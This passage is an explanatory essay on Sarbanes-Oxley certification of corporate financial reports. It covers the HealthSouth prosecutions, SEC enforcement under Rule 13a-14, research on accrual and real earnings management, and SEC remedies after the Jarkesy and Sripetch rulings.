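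Ignorance is still a defence, because the statements on accuracy depend on the officer's knowledge. Biden told the Senate that section 906 would not punish mistakes or even sloppiness, but he also warned executives to "watch your books and not bury your heads in the sand!" An officer who has certified a system for bringing him material information will struggle to explain why he never received it. *Business Crimes Bulletin* expected this to weaken the defence considerably. It added that under other criminal statutes courts have treated people who deliberately avoid the facts as if they knew them.

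The SEC estimated that certification would take officers of a foreign company only five more hours per annual report, for "reading and thinking critically" about it, and assumed that companies already had suitable procedures. *Business Crimes Bulletin* described companies spending heavily on outside accountants and lawyers to review those procedures. Many also began to collect sub-certifications, written assurances from the subordinates who supply the figures, although the rule doesn't require them. The SEC let each company design its own process and recommended only a disclosure committee, a group of managers that decides what investors need to be told.

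### One quarter's sign-off

The manufacturer's third quarter ends on 30 September. A plant manager wants to count a $1.5 million order in that quarter, although the goods will not ship until 9 October.

In the first week of October, head office asks the controller who keeps the plant's books to sign a form confirming that every sale he recorded had shipped by 30 September and that he knows of no fraud. He signs it, and the plant manager and the head of the division sign similar forms. The disclosure committee then compares the draft report with these forms, board papers and the company's press releases, while the auditors and lawyers send comments. *Is it time to take a fresh look at disclosure controls*, a guide from the law firm BCLP, recommends that the CEO and CFO meet the audit committee before they sign, to review the procedures and any problems that came up. In early November both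 officers sign their certificates, and the company files them with the report.

The October sale can get through only if the controller lies in writing. If the controller crosses out the line about shipping, the committee has to ask why, and if the CFO signs anyway, prosecutors can use that document to show what the CFO knew. A CFO who ordered the false entry needs the controller, and perhaps the shipping manager, to sign for it. Each additional signer might refuse or later report the fraud, so sub-certification may raise p, the chance of detection, as well as q.

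It also extends the pressure to people the statute does not cover. Rule 13a-14 applies only to a company's principal executive and financial officers, or people who do the same job under another title. David Pruitt ran the finances of one division of L3, so he would not have signed the company's certificate.

But the same forms can protect the executives at the top. If the controller lies and nothing else looks wrong, the CFO's own certificate is honest, and the controller's signed form is evidence of the CFO's good faith. A CEO who would rather not know about problems can collect the forms and ask no questions. *Business Crimes Bulletin* warned that even extensive procedures could create liability if they foreseeably failed to bring serious problems to the officers' attention. The complaint against Kushner likewise suggests that a CEO who was warned directly can't rely on subordinates' forms.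 The forms give much more protection to an executive who received no warning.

### HealthSouth and the criminal cases

The first criminal case arose at HealthSouth, then the largest U.S. provider of outpatient surgery and rehabilitation. The Department of Justice's *Former HealthSouth Chief Financial Officer Agrees to Plead Guilty* (2003) describes charges that senior officers had been inflating earnings since about 1997. They called the shortfall against Wall Street's expectations "the hole" and filled it with false entries they called "dirt".

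Weston Smith was HealthSouth's CFO when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law on 30 July 2002. Bill Owens, another senior executive, later testified that Smith told him on 5 August that he could not sign the certifications and was quitting. According to Owens's account in the Los Angeles Times' *HealthSouth's Alleged Coverup Detailed*, he and Richard Scrushy, the founder and chief executive, proposed to end the fraud, blame the resulting fall in profit on new Medicare rules, and move Smith to a division with clean accounts. Owens said he put the plan to Smith, who agreed the next day after meeting Scrushy. On 14 August, Smith certified a quarterly report that overstated the company's cash by more than $300 million and its total assets by about $1.5 billion.

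The new penalty seems to have affected Smith, who had taken part in the fraud for years but balked within a week of the law. The effect did not last once his colleagues offered him a way out. Smith said years later that the Act was one of his main reasons for leaving HealthSouth, according to The Observer's *Former HealthSouth whistleblower addresses ethics* (2014). He also said that fear had kept the fraud going, because stopping it would have exposed it. Both men had reasons to tell the story in their own favor, since Owens was testifying after a guilty plea and Smith was explaining his own crime. However, their account fits HealthSouth's announcement that August of a $175 million cut in earnings, which the company blamed on Medicare.

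Prosecutors charged Smith in March 2003, in what they believed was the first case of false certification under the Act. Fifteen HealthSouth executives eventually pleaded guilty, including all five who had served as CFO. Smith received 27 months in prison. The Department of Justice charged Malcolm McVay, a later CFO, with knowingly causing a false certification, which carried a maximum of 10 years in prison. He received home detention and probation.

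Scrushy pleaded not guilty. A new indictment cut the counts against him from 85 to 58, including three for false certification. His lawyers argued that section 906 was unconstitutionally vague. The federal trial court disagreed, holding that "fairly presents" and "willfully certifies" were clear enough about what the law required, as Law Journal Newsletters' *Compliance Hotline* (2004) reported. "Willfully" appears only in the 20-year offence, so prosecutors had apparently charged him with that offence, while Smith and McVay, who cooperated, faced the lesser one. This fits Walpin's prediction, but three defendants at one company are weak evidence for it.

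At the trial in 2005, all five former CFOs testified that Scrushy had taken part. Scrushy did not testify, but his defence argued that the CFOs had lied to him for years. Only one of the 36 remaining counts was for false certification. The jury acquitted him on all 36 after 21 days of deliberation, as CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted* reports.

Lawyers disagreed about what the verdict meant for the Act. In the Los Angeles Times' *Hometown Victory for Scrushy* (2005), the defence lawyer Charna Sherman called it a setback for the law, which had proved weaker than Congress intended. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, blamed the trial's location in a city where Scrushy was a well-known philanthropist. Others noted that jurors who were not convinced Scrushy knew of the fraud could not logically convict him of knowingly certifying false reports.

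The last explanation shows a limit of section 906. An officer's signature proves that he vouched for the figures, but not that he knew they were false. Scrushy's jury acquitted him even though it had a certificate with his signature. Bernard Ebbers, the former chief executive of WorldCom, also claimed not to have known about his company's fraud, and a New York jury convicted him the same year without any false-certification charge. Both verdicts depended on whether jurors believed the chief executive or his subordinates.

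This may be why prosecutors have seldom relied on the section. Plourd reported in the magazine *CFO* that the federal Corporate Fraud Task Force, set up in July 2002, had obtained 1,236 convictions, including those of 214 chief executives and presidents and 53 CFOs. Only three of the CFOs were convicted of violating the Sarbanes-Oxley Act directly, and Smith was presumably one of them. By contrast, the Act's new securities fraud offence played a role in more than 50 cases. That offence carries a longer maximum sentence than section 906, applies to anyone and requires no certificate. A prosecutor who can prove that a CFO knew the accounts were false can usually prove fraud as well. A lawyer quoted in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* called false certification "just another variation on the basic charge".

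### How the SEC uses Rule 13a-14

The SEC has a lower burden of proof than a prosecutor, but Steinberg and Steinberg (2025) reviewed more than two decades of its enforcement and concluded that it had neglected its certification rule, Rule 13a-14. Their findings are summarised in *Unflexed Muscle* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. From 2020 to 2024 the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions against CEOs and CFOs under the rule. It has never brought a case solely over a negligent certification, and apparently only one solely over a knowingly false certification. In nearly all the other cases, it added the certification charge to a fraud claim. Most defendants ran small companies, and the SEC brought almost no cases against officers of companies in the S&P 500, an index of the largest U.S. companies.

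*SOX 302 Certifications* (Zito, 2020), a practising lawyer's review of five years of cases, found that the SEC was reluctant to pursue a false certification unless there was underlying fraud or a serious accounting irregularity.

Steinberg and Steinberg call this a deliberate policy. They argue that the rule covers negligence as well as intent, so the SEC is choosing not to bring easy cases. They contrast the two dozen actions with the SEC's total of 583 enforcement actions in fiscal 2024, but that comparison exaggerates the neglect because many of those actions had nothing to do with a public company's accounts. The earlier figure of 54 accounting notices a year is a fairer comparison, although it comes from 2001 to 2014. At that rate there would be about 270 notices in five years, and even then fewer than one in ten would involve a certification charge.

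A more innocent explanation for the scarcity of standalone cases is that the SEC can sue a CFO for fraud under section 10(b) if it can show that the CFO knew the accounts were false. A separate case about the certificate would punish the same conduct as a lesser charge. The number of standalone cases is therefore a poor measure of how many dishonest executives the SEC pursues, because it depends on how the SEC labels its charges.

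This explanation works less well for careless executives, who have not committed fraud. How far Rule 13a-14 reaches them depends on the clause. If an officer carelessly but honestly believes a false figure, his statements on accuracy may well be true, because they cover only what he knows. But an officer who never read the report or never evaluated the controls has made a false statement whatever he believed. Zito goes further, writing that section 302 implies strict liability, meaning liability without fault, which is hard to reconcile with the words "based on my knowledge".

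The SEC can also charge carelessness in other ways, such as under the negligence provisions of section 17(a), which it used against ADM's former CFO. Rule 13a-14 could cover careless certifications that those provisions miss, because it does not require an offer or sale of securities. In practice, the SEC seems to use the rule mainly in negotiation. Steinberg and Steinberg found that the SEC has settled many certification claims on the basis of negligence but adds a fraud claim if the executive contests the case. Executives who settle get the milder charge, which is similar to how Walpin expected prosecutors to use the two levels of section 906.

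The tilt in enforcement towards small companies could reflect the SEC's reluctance to pursue executives at large ones or the difficulty of proving cases against them. The chief executive of a company with thirty employees may deal with the auditors himself, as Kushner did. But a false entry at a company with 50,000 passes through several layers of people who have each signed for it, so the chief executive can say he relied on their signed forms. Steinberg and Steinberg suspect reluctance, partly because the SEC also makes little use of section 20(a) of the 1934 Act, which can hold people liable for violations by those they control.

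The near-absence of large-company officers from certification cases is better evidence for their view than the lack of standalone cases. Adding a certification charge to a fraud case takes the SEC almost no extra work, because it has to prove the same facts anyway. If the SEC regularly sued the chief executives of the largest companies for accounting fraud, certification charges against them would probably be fairly common. Their rarity suggests that such suits are rare too, but it doesn't show whether those executives rarely misreport or the SEC can rarely prove that they did so knowingly.

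## Whether certification changed financial reporting

Prosecutors and the SEC have seldom punished anyone for a false certification, but that alone doesn't show that certification failed, because there is nothing to punish when the threat deters an executive from misreporting. Researchers have looked for certification's effect in share prices and reported profits.

### The sworn statements of 2002

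The SEC's order of June 2002 offers the closest thing to a direct test, because it applied only to companies with revenue above $1.2 billion in 2001. Their CEOs and CFOs had to swear that their latest annual and quarterly reports were accurate, or explain under oath why they could not. The deadline was 14 August for the 688 companies, out of 947, whose financial year ended in December. From late July the SEC posted a daily list of the companies that had complied.

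Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2002), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, examined whether the oaths moved share prices. Such studies measure a share's abnormal return, which is its actual return on the day minus the return expected from its usual relationship to the market. They found no significant abnormal returns, either at companies that certified or at those that missed the deadline.

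More than 95 percent of the 688 companies certified on time. The rest were either in bankruptcy or already had well-publicised accounting problems, so their failure to certify can't have surprised many investors. "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad," Haslem told Florida State University (2007). But *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006), which studied the same order, found that the shares of certifying companies did rise on average. Since the two studies disagree, the average effect is probably small and dependent on which companies and dates are studied.

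*Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2005) found a clearer effect among 40 parent companies of banks, all of which certified. The first two, North Fork and Hibernia, certified on 31 July, and their shares gained over 2 percent more than the market for bank shares would predict. Shares of banks that had not yet certified also rose that day, by roughly half a percent or more, presumably because investors inferred that those banks would certify too. Adding each bank's gain on 31 July to its gain on its own certification day gives 0.85 to 1 percent.

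The Sarbanes-Oxley Act had become law the day before, so the gain could have been a response to the Act. Hirtle looked at the 25 next largest banks, which the order did not cover, and found no significant gain on the same days. The banks outside the order were much smaller, but the smaller banks under the order did gain. Her result still depends heavily on a single day, and any other news on 31 July that helped only the banks under the order would have produced the same pattern.

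She attributes the difference from the wider studies to banks being hard to judge from outside. Much of a bank's value lies in loans to businesses that outsiders know little about, and a bank can change its trading positions within days. The gains were larger at banks with more risky lending or easily sold assets, and at banks whose debt the rating agencies disagreed about. Investors value an oath more when they have more doubts about a company, and a small gain at 40 banks could easily disappear in an average over 688 companies. Who swore the oath also seems to have mattered. Zhang and Wiersema (2009) found a better share price reaction where the chief executive owned more of the company's shares and sat on more outside boards.

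### What a share price can show about deterrence

A price reaction measures what investors learned from the oath, not whether it deterred executives from misreporting. Most of the companies had already published their annual reports for 2001 and first-quarter reports for 2002, so the order could deter falsification only in their second-quarter reports, also due by 14 August. The order set no penalties of its own, so only the ordinary penalties for fraud applied. Investors also can't tell a false oath from a true one on the day it is signed. HealthSouth's Weston Smith signed his false certificate on 14 August, the deadline.

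Even a very persuasive oath would move prices only slightly. Suppose investors think there is a 2 percent chance that a company's accounts are false, and that exposure would cut its share price by 30 percent. An oath that removed all doubt would raise the price by about 0.6 percent. With the same 30 percent loss, the gain Hirtle reported would mean that investors lowered their estimate of the chance of false accounts by about three percentage points. That is a large change, but investors could have been wrong.

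Certification could have deterred misreporting even if share prices did not move when executives certified. Investors might have expected better reporting, and raised prices, as soon as the SEC proposed the oath. Hirtle found no price reaction on the day in May when the SEC's chairman announced the plan or the day in June when the SEC issued the order, though investors could have anticipated those events too.

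She also offers more direct evidence on later reporting, which she calls preliminary. In the year after certification, analysts' forecasts of the banks' earnings varied less, perhaps because the banks had better procedures or simply because the scandals had died down.

### Measuring manipulation that nobody admitted

To study what executives did, researchers need a measure that also covers companies that were never caught misreporting. Most use accruals, the difference between a company's profit and the cash its operations bring in. Accruals are usually legitimate. For example, a factory that spreads the cost of a machine over ten years reports less profit than operating cash, and a growing company reports sales that customers have not yet paid for. Researchers therefore predict how large a company's accruals should be and call the difference between the actual and predicted amounts "discretionary".

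The usual method is a version of the Jones model, named after the accounting researcher who published it in 1991. In dollars, its prediction is

normal accruals = a + b × (change in revenue − change in unpaid customer bills) + c × (value of plant and equipment)

The researcher estimates a, b and c from companies in the same industry and year, dividing every figure by the previous year's total assets to adjust for company size. The researcher uses the whole change in revenue for the estimate, but subtracts the growth in customers' unpaid bills from it for the prediction, because otherwise a sale booked too early would count as normal growth.

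Suppose the manufacturer's CFO books the January sale in December. Revenue has grown by $10 million, customers' unpaid bills have grown by $4 million, and the plant is worth $50 million. If a is negligible, b is 0.10 and c is −0.06, normal accruals are $0.6 million minus $3 million, or −$2.4 million. The company reports a profit of $10.2 million on cash flow of $11.8 million, so its actual accruals are −$1.6 million and its discretionary accruals are $0.8 million. The false entry accounts for $0.4 million of that. The other $0.4 million would be there even if the CFO had been honest, because the model doesn't fit this company perfectly.

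### What changed after 2002

*Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2007) applied this method to 8,157 nonfinancial companies from 1987 to 2005. It used the absolute size of discretionary accruals, which counts accruals that lower profit as well as those that raise it, because inflating profit in one year tends to depress it in a later one. The measure grew by 0.3 percent of assets a year. It was 2.7 percentage points above that trend in 2000 and 2001, and 1.5 points below it from 2002 to 2005. Accruals that raised profit fell about three times as much as those that lowered it.

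Cohen and colleagues looked for three signs of real earnings management, again by comparing each company with what its industry and sales would predict. The first was low cash flow relative to sales, which results from discounts and easy credit terms. The second was high production, because making more goods than the company can sell spreads fixed factory costs over more units and lowers the reported cost of each unit sold. The third was low spending on research, advertising and overheads. They combined the three into one index, which had been drifting down but rose after 2002.

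They also examined companies that had only just reached a profit target, where manipulation is most likely.

| Companies that just managed to | Discretionary accruals before the Act, percent of assets | After | Real earnings management index before the Act | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a loss | 7.3 | 5.2 | −0.114 | 0.010 |
| Match last year's profit | 4.8 | 2.9 | −0.103 | 0.004 |
| Meet analysts' forecasts, by a cent a share or less | 3.2 | 2.4 | −0.087 | −0.034 |

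In all three groups, accruals fell and the index rose. The evidence on executives' pay is consistent with this shift. Executives with more shares and unvested options had more to gain from a high share price and tended to have larger discretionary accruals. After 2002 that link weakened, and these executives made more use of real earnings management. The published version, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), qualifies the finding about options. Options that executives already held were associated with more profit-raising accruals, while new grants were associated with fewer, perhaps because executives want a low share price on the day they receive options.

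The evidence on accruals is firmer than the evidence on real earnings management. Companies that had only just reached a target scored lower on the real index than other companies, both before and after the Act, which is odd if they used real earnings management to reach it. The index is also hard to interpret because the paper describes adding production costs and discretionary spending with the same sign, although real earnings management should raise the first and lower the second. Unusual cash flow also rose after 2002, which would fit cuts to research but not price discounts.

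### Hitting the target without breaking the law

A shift to real methods would make sense for an executive who had become more afraid of liability. Suppose the manufacturer's profit is again $9.8 million, and the CFO needs $10 million for the $300,000 bonus. Booking the January sale early carries an expected sanction of $100,000, which leaves a net gain of $200,000. Cancelling $200,000 of research also reaches the target and is legal, but it will hurt later results and cost the CFO $150,000 in future bonuses, which leaves a net gain of $150,000. The CFO falsifies the accounts because the net gain is $50,000 higher.

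Now suppose that certification doubles the expected sanction to $200,000. The false sale is then worth only $100,000 to the CFO, who cancels the research instead. The accounts are now accurate, but shareholders are $300,000 worse off if the research would have earned the company $500,000. The company will report that it missed its target only when the false sale and the research cut would each cost the CFO more than the bonus is worth.

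*Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management* (Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek, 2025) gives a similar example from the company's side. A company that normally earns $40 a year has a bad year in which its sales fall by $10. Its managers can hide the fall by understating unpaid debts or by cutting spending on things like advertising.

| What the managers do | Profit in the bad year | Profit the next year | Total over five years |
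|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | $30 | $40 | $190 |
| Understate unpaid debts | $40 | $30 | $190 |
| Cut spending by $10 | $40 | $25 | $185 |

The accounting trick moves $10 of profit from one year to the other. The spending cut loses $15 of sales the next year, so the company ends up $5 poorer. The $15 is based on the assumption that the company was spending the right amount. If its managers had been wasting money on advertising, the cut would have saved money. The table also leaves out the investors who bought shares at a price based on the false figure, and any fines or lawsuits that follow.

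Executives seem willing to make such cuts. In a survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, quoted by Cohen and colleagues, 80 percent said they would reduce research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project, even if it meant a small loss of value. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal concluded in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* that companies destroy more value in pursuit of earnings targets than investors lost in the high-profile frauds of the time. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a law could do a lot of harm if it prevented a few frauds but pushed many honest companies towards real earnings management. *The Economic Effects of Earnings Management Pre- and Post-SOX* also found that increased real earnings management lowered the value of companies, and that investors were slow to notice.

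### Whether companies really switched

Later researchers have had trouble confirming the switch. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, repeated the original work with what they call mixed success. Their results support many of its conclusions, but the two trends depend partly on how the study is designed. They also found that companies' tendency to substitute one method for the other weakened after the Act. If the Act had caused the switch, that tendency should have been at least as strong as before.

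Espahbodi, Espahbodi and Kose (2021), in *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods*, contradict the finding on real earnings management. In data from 1996 to 2018, they found that it fell after the new regulations and stayed lower. Accrual earnings management also fell at first, but once they allowed for other influences, it later returned to its earlier level. If so, the harm from substitution may be smaller than Cohen and colleagues feared, but the benefit of the regulations may be smaller too. The effect on accruals would be expected to fade if fear after Enron caused most of the initial drop, or if, as in the *Everlasting Fraud* model, the people watching for fraud relax once there is less of it.

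All these studies measure earnings management indirectly, and some accounting researchers think the usual measures are badly flawed. In Cohen and colleagues' sample, the average discretionary accrual, ignoring its sign, was 11 percent of the company's assets. For a manufacturer with $100 million of assets, that would be $11 million, more than its profit. Cohen and colleagues examined 12 companies with very high values and found that more than half had made large write-offs, while the others had been through mergers or had fast-growing inventories and unpaid bills. All of these can happen at companies that report honestly. But the measure does pick up some fraud, since all but one of the companies in the accounting scandals ranked near the top on it in 2000 and 2001.

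Cohen and colleagues argue that errors in the measure would make their results less precise without biasing them. That holds only if the errors did not change around 2002. A recession, for example, brings write-offs, which the model may count as manipulation. Cohen and colleagues controlled for economic growth and still found a decline. Write-offs also reduce profit, so they do not easily explain why accruals that raise profit fell the most.

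In a 2013 article that Gerakos and colleagues cite, Ball called the belief that earnings management is "rife" one of the "most incorrect" in accounting research. He considered the supposed amounts of it implausibly large. He argued that auditors see a company's records and have good reason to look for manipulation, so it would be strange if they kept missing what academics could find in published totals.

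Gerakos and colleagues try to avoid the problem by looking at the following year's results. A CFO who understates unpaid debts this year must report worse accruals the next, while one who cuts advertising should see worse cash flow. They compared 3,268 annual records of companies whose profits had risen slightly without sales growth, which looks suspicious, with 19,597 records of companies whose sales had also grown. For each extra dollar of profit, the next year's change in profit was about 14 cents worse at the suspicious companies than at the others. About 8 cents of this came through cash and 6 through accruals, which suggests that companies use both methods.

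The evidence is weaker than it looks, because an honest but temporary cost saving can raise a company's profit without raising its sales, and that saving would also disappear from next year's cash flow. The paper is also inconsistent, attributing 65 percent of the manipulation to accruals in its introduction but 30 percent in its results section.

Gerakos and colleagues found signs only of accrual manipulation in fourth-quarter results that just met analysts' forecasts. They point out that managers have little time to change a company's operations in the last weeks of a quarter. A CFO who discovers a small shortfall in late December may have no lawful way to close it. In those weeks, fear of liability could lead the CFO to report the missed target honestly rather than cut research.

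### Separating certification from the other changes

Even if the fall in accrual manipulation was real, certification may not have caused it. Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, and executives saw their peers' frauds in the news. Besides requiring certification, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines auditors, and gave each company's audit committee control over hiring the auditor. It also required the partner in charge of an audit to change every five years and banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reports that non-audit services fell from about half of what audit clients paid their auditors in 2002 to about a fifth in 2005.

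The Act's most contested requirement, section 404(b), made auditors report on a company's internal controls, its safeguards against errors and fraud in the accounts. The first auditing standard for these reports came in 2004, in the middle of the period that Cohen and colleagues treat as "after the Act". They do not credit the Act alone for the changes they found, and say that more watchful investors and auditors may also have contributed.

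Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They conclude that the quality of financial reporting seems to have improved, but that research on the cause is weak. Surveys suggest that company officers and investors believe the Act improved reporting. These people know their companies well, but because all the changes happened together, they too would have difficulty telling which one caused any improvement.

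The best way to measure the effect of certification would be to compare companies that had to certify with similar ones that did not. The SEC's order of June 2002 briefly created two such groups, but Congress extended the duty to all public companies within weeks. The law also required an auditor's report on internal controls, but the SEC repeatedly postponed this requirement for companies worth less than $75 million, and Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010. Because these companies still had to certify their accounts, comparing them with slightly larger ones could show the effect of the auditor's report but not of certification.

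Before the Act, some companies included a certificate voluntarily. *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that those companies were less likely to inflate their earnings, and suggested that mandatory certification might make other companies more credible. That doesn't follow from the finding. Honest CFOs have less to fear from signing, so honest companies were probably more likely to volunteer. When every CFO has to sign, signing no longer helps identify the honest companies. Mandatory certification could still deter dishonest CFOs by adding to their legal risk, but comparing volunteers with other companies can't show whether it does.

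Laboratory experiments avoid this difficulty because researchers can change one rule at a time. *Financial Reporting Regulation in the Laboratory* tested limits on earnings management and the possibility of an audit. A tight limit and the possibility of an audit each made reported earnings more informative and market prices more accurate, while a weak limit made earnings less informative and prices less accurate. Audits did more for overall welfare than limits did, because they suppressed manipulation directly. Limits led people to spend too much on costly signals, which are expenses meant to convince the market that a company is good.

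The experiment supports the idea that the chance of an inspection can restrain misreporting by itself, but its participants didn't face prison or the loss of a career, so it can't show how a CFO would respond to section 906. The result also gives a reason to doubt that certification caused most of the improvement after 2002, because the new inspections of auditors and the audits of controls raised the chance of discovery directly, which an executive's signature does only indirectly.

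## SEC enforcement against executives and its deterrent effect

An executive who signs a false certificate faces no penalty until someone brings a case. The SEC can't imprison anybody, but it has to prove less than a prosecutor, and it can take an executive's money and bar him from serving as an officer or director of a public company. Two recent Supreme Court rulings have changed how it can impose these sanctions, and it now files fewer than half as many cases as it did in 2023.

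### From a tip to a charge

In the earlier example, the manufacturer's CFO booked a $1.5 million January sale in December and collected a $300,000 bonus. A shipping clerk who noticed could tell the SEC, which received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2025, which ended on 30 September (SEC, 2026). The clerk might also receive an award. Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) reports that the SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 whistleblowers in fiscal 2026, or about $2.4 million each. But the agency received about 26,000 whistleblower tips that year, so an award is unlikely.

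A restatement can also start an investigation, because the company publicly admits that its figures were wrong. In either case, the SEC's enforcement staff ask for documents and can subpoena testimony. Here they would want the shipping records, the emails from the last days of December and any form on which the controller confirmed that every sale had shipped. The SEC sometimes reduces or drops the penalty for a company that reports its own violation and cooperates, so the manufacturer has a reason to hand these over quickly, even though that goes against the CFO's interests.

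Most SEC investigations seem to end without charges. In fiscal 2025 the agency closed 1,095 matters this way and filed 303 standalone actions, which exclude late-filing cases and cases that merely follow an earlier conviction or injunction. By those figures, nearly four in five ended without charges, but the ratio is rough because one investigation can lead to several cases and the SEC's new leaders may have been closing old files.

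If SEC staff want to charge the CFO, they normally send a Wells notice, which sets out the charges they intend to recommend. The CFO's lawyers can argue in writing that the case is weak. The SEC's commissioners then decide whether to sue or accept a settlement.

Executives who settle usually neither admit nor deny the findings, as at ADM. Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reports that the former CFO of a financial holding company settled that year after having its annual report filed before the auditors gave their final approval. The SEC long barred people who settled from publicly denying the allegations, but it has rescinded that policy. A CFO can therefore pay the penalty, accept the order and tell the next employer that the SEC was wrong. If the damage to an executive's reputation is a large part of the punishment, settling is now a lighter punishment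 than it was.

In 2022, the SEC sued Brian Hutchison, the former chief executive of the medical technology company RTI Surgical, alleging that RTI had shipped customers' orders early to meet quarterly revenue targets. Hutchison fought the case, but in August 2026 a federal court in Washington granted the SEC most of what it sought without a trial, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for August 2026* (2026). The court found it beyond dispute that RTI shipped orders early, that Hutchison knew about the practice and its risk to future revenue, and that investors had not been told enough about the practice. Some questions about a separate $7.2 million item still await trial.

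RTI's case is closer to the discount that the manufacturer's CFO might offer to bring a delivery forward than to the false December entry. The customers had placed the orders and the goods had left the warehouse, but Hutchison was liable because of what RTI left out of its reports. Real earnings management is therefore a less safe alternative to falsifying the accounts than it first seems, at least when it moves sales forward from the next quarter and investors mistake the result for growth. Research cuts are harder to challenge on these grounds if the company reports the lower spending.

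### What the SEC can take from an executive

An injunction, the SEC's oldest remedy, orders a person not to break the law again. It requires nothing new of an honest executive, but a court can punish anyone who violates it. The other main remedies are disgorgement, a civil penalty and an officer-and-director bar.

Disgorgement can't deter much by itself. If the manufacturer's CFO has to repay the $300,000 bonus, he is no worse off than if he had never received it, and if the chance of repayment is only one in ten, he keeps $270,000 on average. To remove the incentive at those odds, the SEC would have to take $3 million, which is the bonus plus a $2.7 million penalty.

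The settlements at ADM fell far short of that multiple. Vince Macciocchi, whom the SEC charged under provisions that require scienter, disgorged $330,000 and paid a $125,000 penalty. An executive who expected those terms would lose money on average by misreporting only if the chance of having to pay exceeded 73 percent. For Ray Young, the former CFO, the threshold is 86 percent, although he faced only negligence charges, and a careless officer may not have weighed the risk at all. These calculations leave out interest, legal fees, lost jobs and Macciocchi's three-year ban, and they assume that the disgorged amount was the whole gain.

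In fiscal 2026, the SEC obtained $752 million in disgorgement and interest and $343 million in civil penalties, or 46 cents in penalties for each dollar of disgorgement and interest (SEC 2026). At that ratio, these payments alone deter misreporting only if the chance of having to pay is above 69 percent, about twice the one-in-three chance of detection that Dyck and colleagues estimated. But the totals include companies as well as individuals, and the ratio varies widely from year to year. In fiscal 2022, penalties were nearly twice as large as disgorgement.

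Much of the deterrence therefore depends on the officer-and-director bar. Suppose a CFO earns $800,000 a year and could earn $300,000 in a job that the bar doesn't cover. A five-year bar would cost him $2.5 million, more than eight times the bonus, and an insurer can't serve the bar for him. A CFO who planned to retire next spring would lose nothing. The bar also adds less than it appears to when nobody would have hired the person anyway, and 93 percent of the people in Karpoff, Lee and Martin's enforcement cases lost their jobs. The bar is also meant to keep the same person from misreporting again at another company.

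In August 2026, the SEC sued three former executives of Tricolor, a Texas lender that made car loans to people with poor credit. The SEC (2026) alleges that Tricolor pledged the same loans to more than one set of lenders and investors, and altered its records so that loans in default looked as if borrowers were still paying. Tricolor went bankrupt in September 2025, owing investors in its loan-backed securities more than $945 million. The SEC is seeking injunctions, disgorgement and penalties from all three executives, and bars against the chief executive, Daniel Chu, and the CFO, Jerome Kollar. It also charged Chu as a person who controlled the violator, a theory that Steinberg and Steinberg say it rarely uses. Prosecutors had already brought criminal charges against all three in December 2025, so the SEC's case adds little to the legal threat they face.

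### Jury trials after *Jarkesy*

Until 2024 the SEC could often choose whether to seek a penalty in federal court, where a jury finds the facts, or in its own proceedings. An administrative law judge employed by the SEC usually presided over these proceedings and could admit hearsay that a court would exclude. The commissioners could review the result. A court could too, but it had to accept the SEC's findings of fact if the evidence was sufficient. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 had expanded these proceedings by allowing the SEC to impose civil penalties in them.

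After an in-house proceeding, the SEC ordered George Jarkesy, an investment adviser, and his firm to pay a $300,000 penalty. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy et al* (2024), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Constitution entitles a defendant to a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. The Seventh Amendment preserves juries for the kinds of suit that the old common-law courts heard, as opposed to the courts of equity, which gave remedies such as injunctions. The majority thought the remedy almost settled the matter, because a penalty exists to punish or deter rather than to restore the earlier position, and only common-law courts imposed penalties of that kind. Securities fraud also closely resembles common-law fraud.

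Little has changed for executives who settle. The SEC still issued its 2026 order against ADM and two of its officers administratively, because they had agreed to it. An executive who refuses to settle now gets a jury, ordinary rules of evidence and a judge with life tenure. Imposing a contested penalty therefore costs the SEC more, so an executive's lawyers can probably bargain for a better settlement. That would somewhat reduce q (the chance of a sanction after detection) or the size of the penalty in the expected-sanction formula.

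The effect of *Jarkesy* may be small. Juries sometimes side with the SEC, which lists three trials from fiscal 2025 that it won at least in part, one after less than two hours of deliberation. But none of them concerned the accounts of a large company, where the facts are harder to explain. An executive also doesn't get a jury trial if the important facts are beyond dispute, as happened in Hutchison's case. *Jarkesy* can't explain much of the first fall in the SEC's caseload, when total actions dropped by a quarter in fiscal 2024, because the Court ruled only three months before that year ended.

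### Disgorgement after *Sripetch*

For most of the SEC's history, Congress gave it no express power to order disgorgement. From the 1970s, lower courts allowed it anyway under their general power to do justice alongside an injunction, and the SEC began collecting more than defendants had gained and sending money to the Treasury. The Supreme Court began limiting and defining the remedy in 2017, when it applied the five-year time limit for penalties. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), it held that the SEC may take only net profits and that the award must be for the victims. Congress responded within months by writing disgorgement into the statute, with a time limit of five or ten years depending on the violation.

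In *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument that the SEC must prove investors lost money before a court can order disgorgement. Ongkaruck Sripetch had run schemes involving at least 20 penny-stock companies, buying shares, promoting them and selling once the price rose. He agreed that a court could order disgorgement, but when the SEC asked for more than $4.1 million, he objected that without a proven loss there were no victims.

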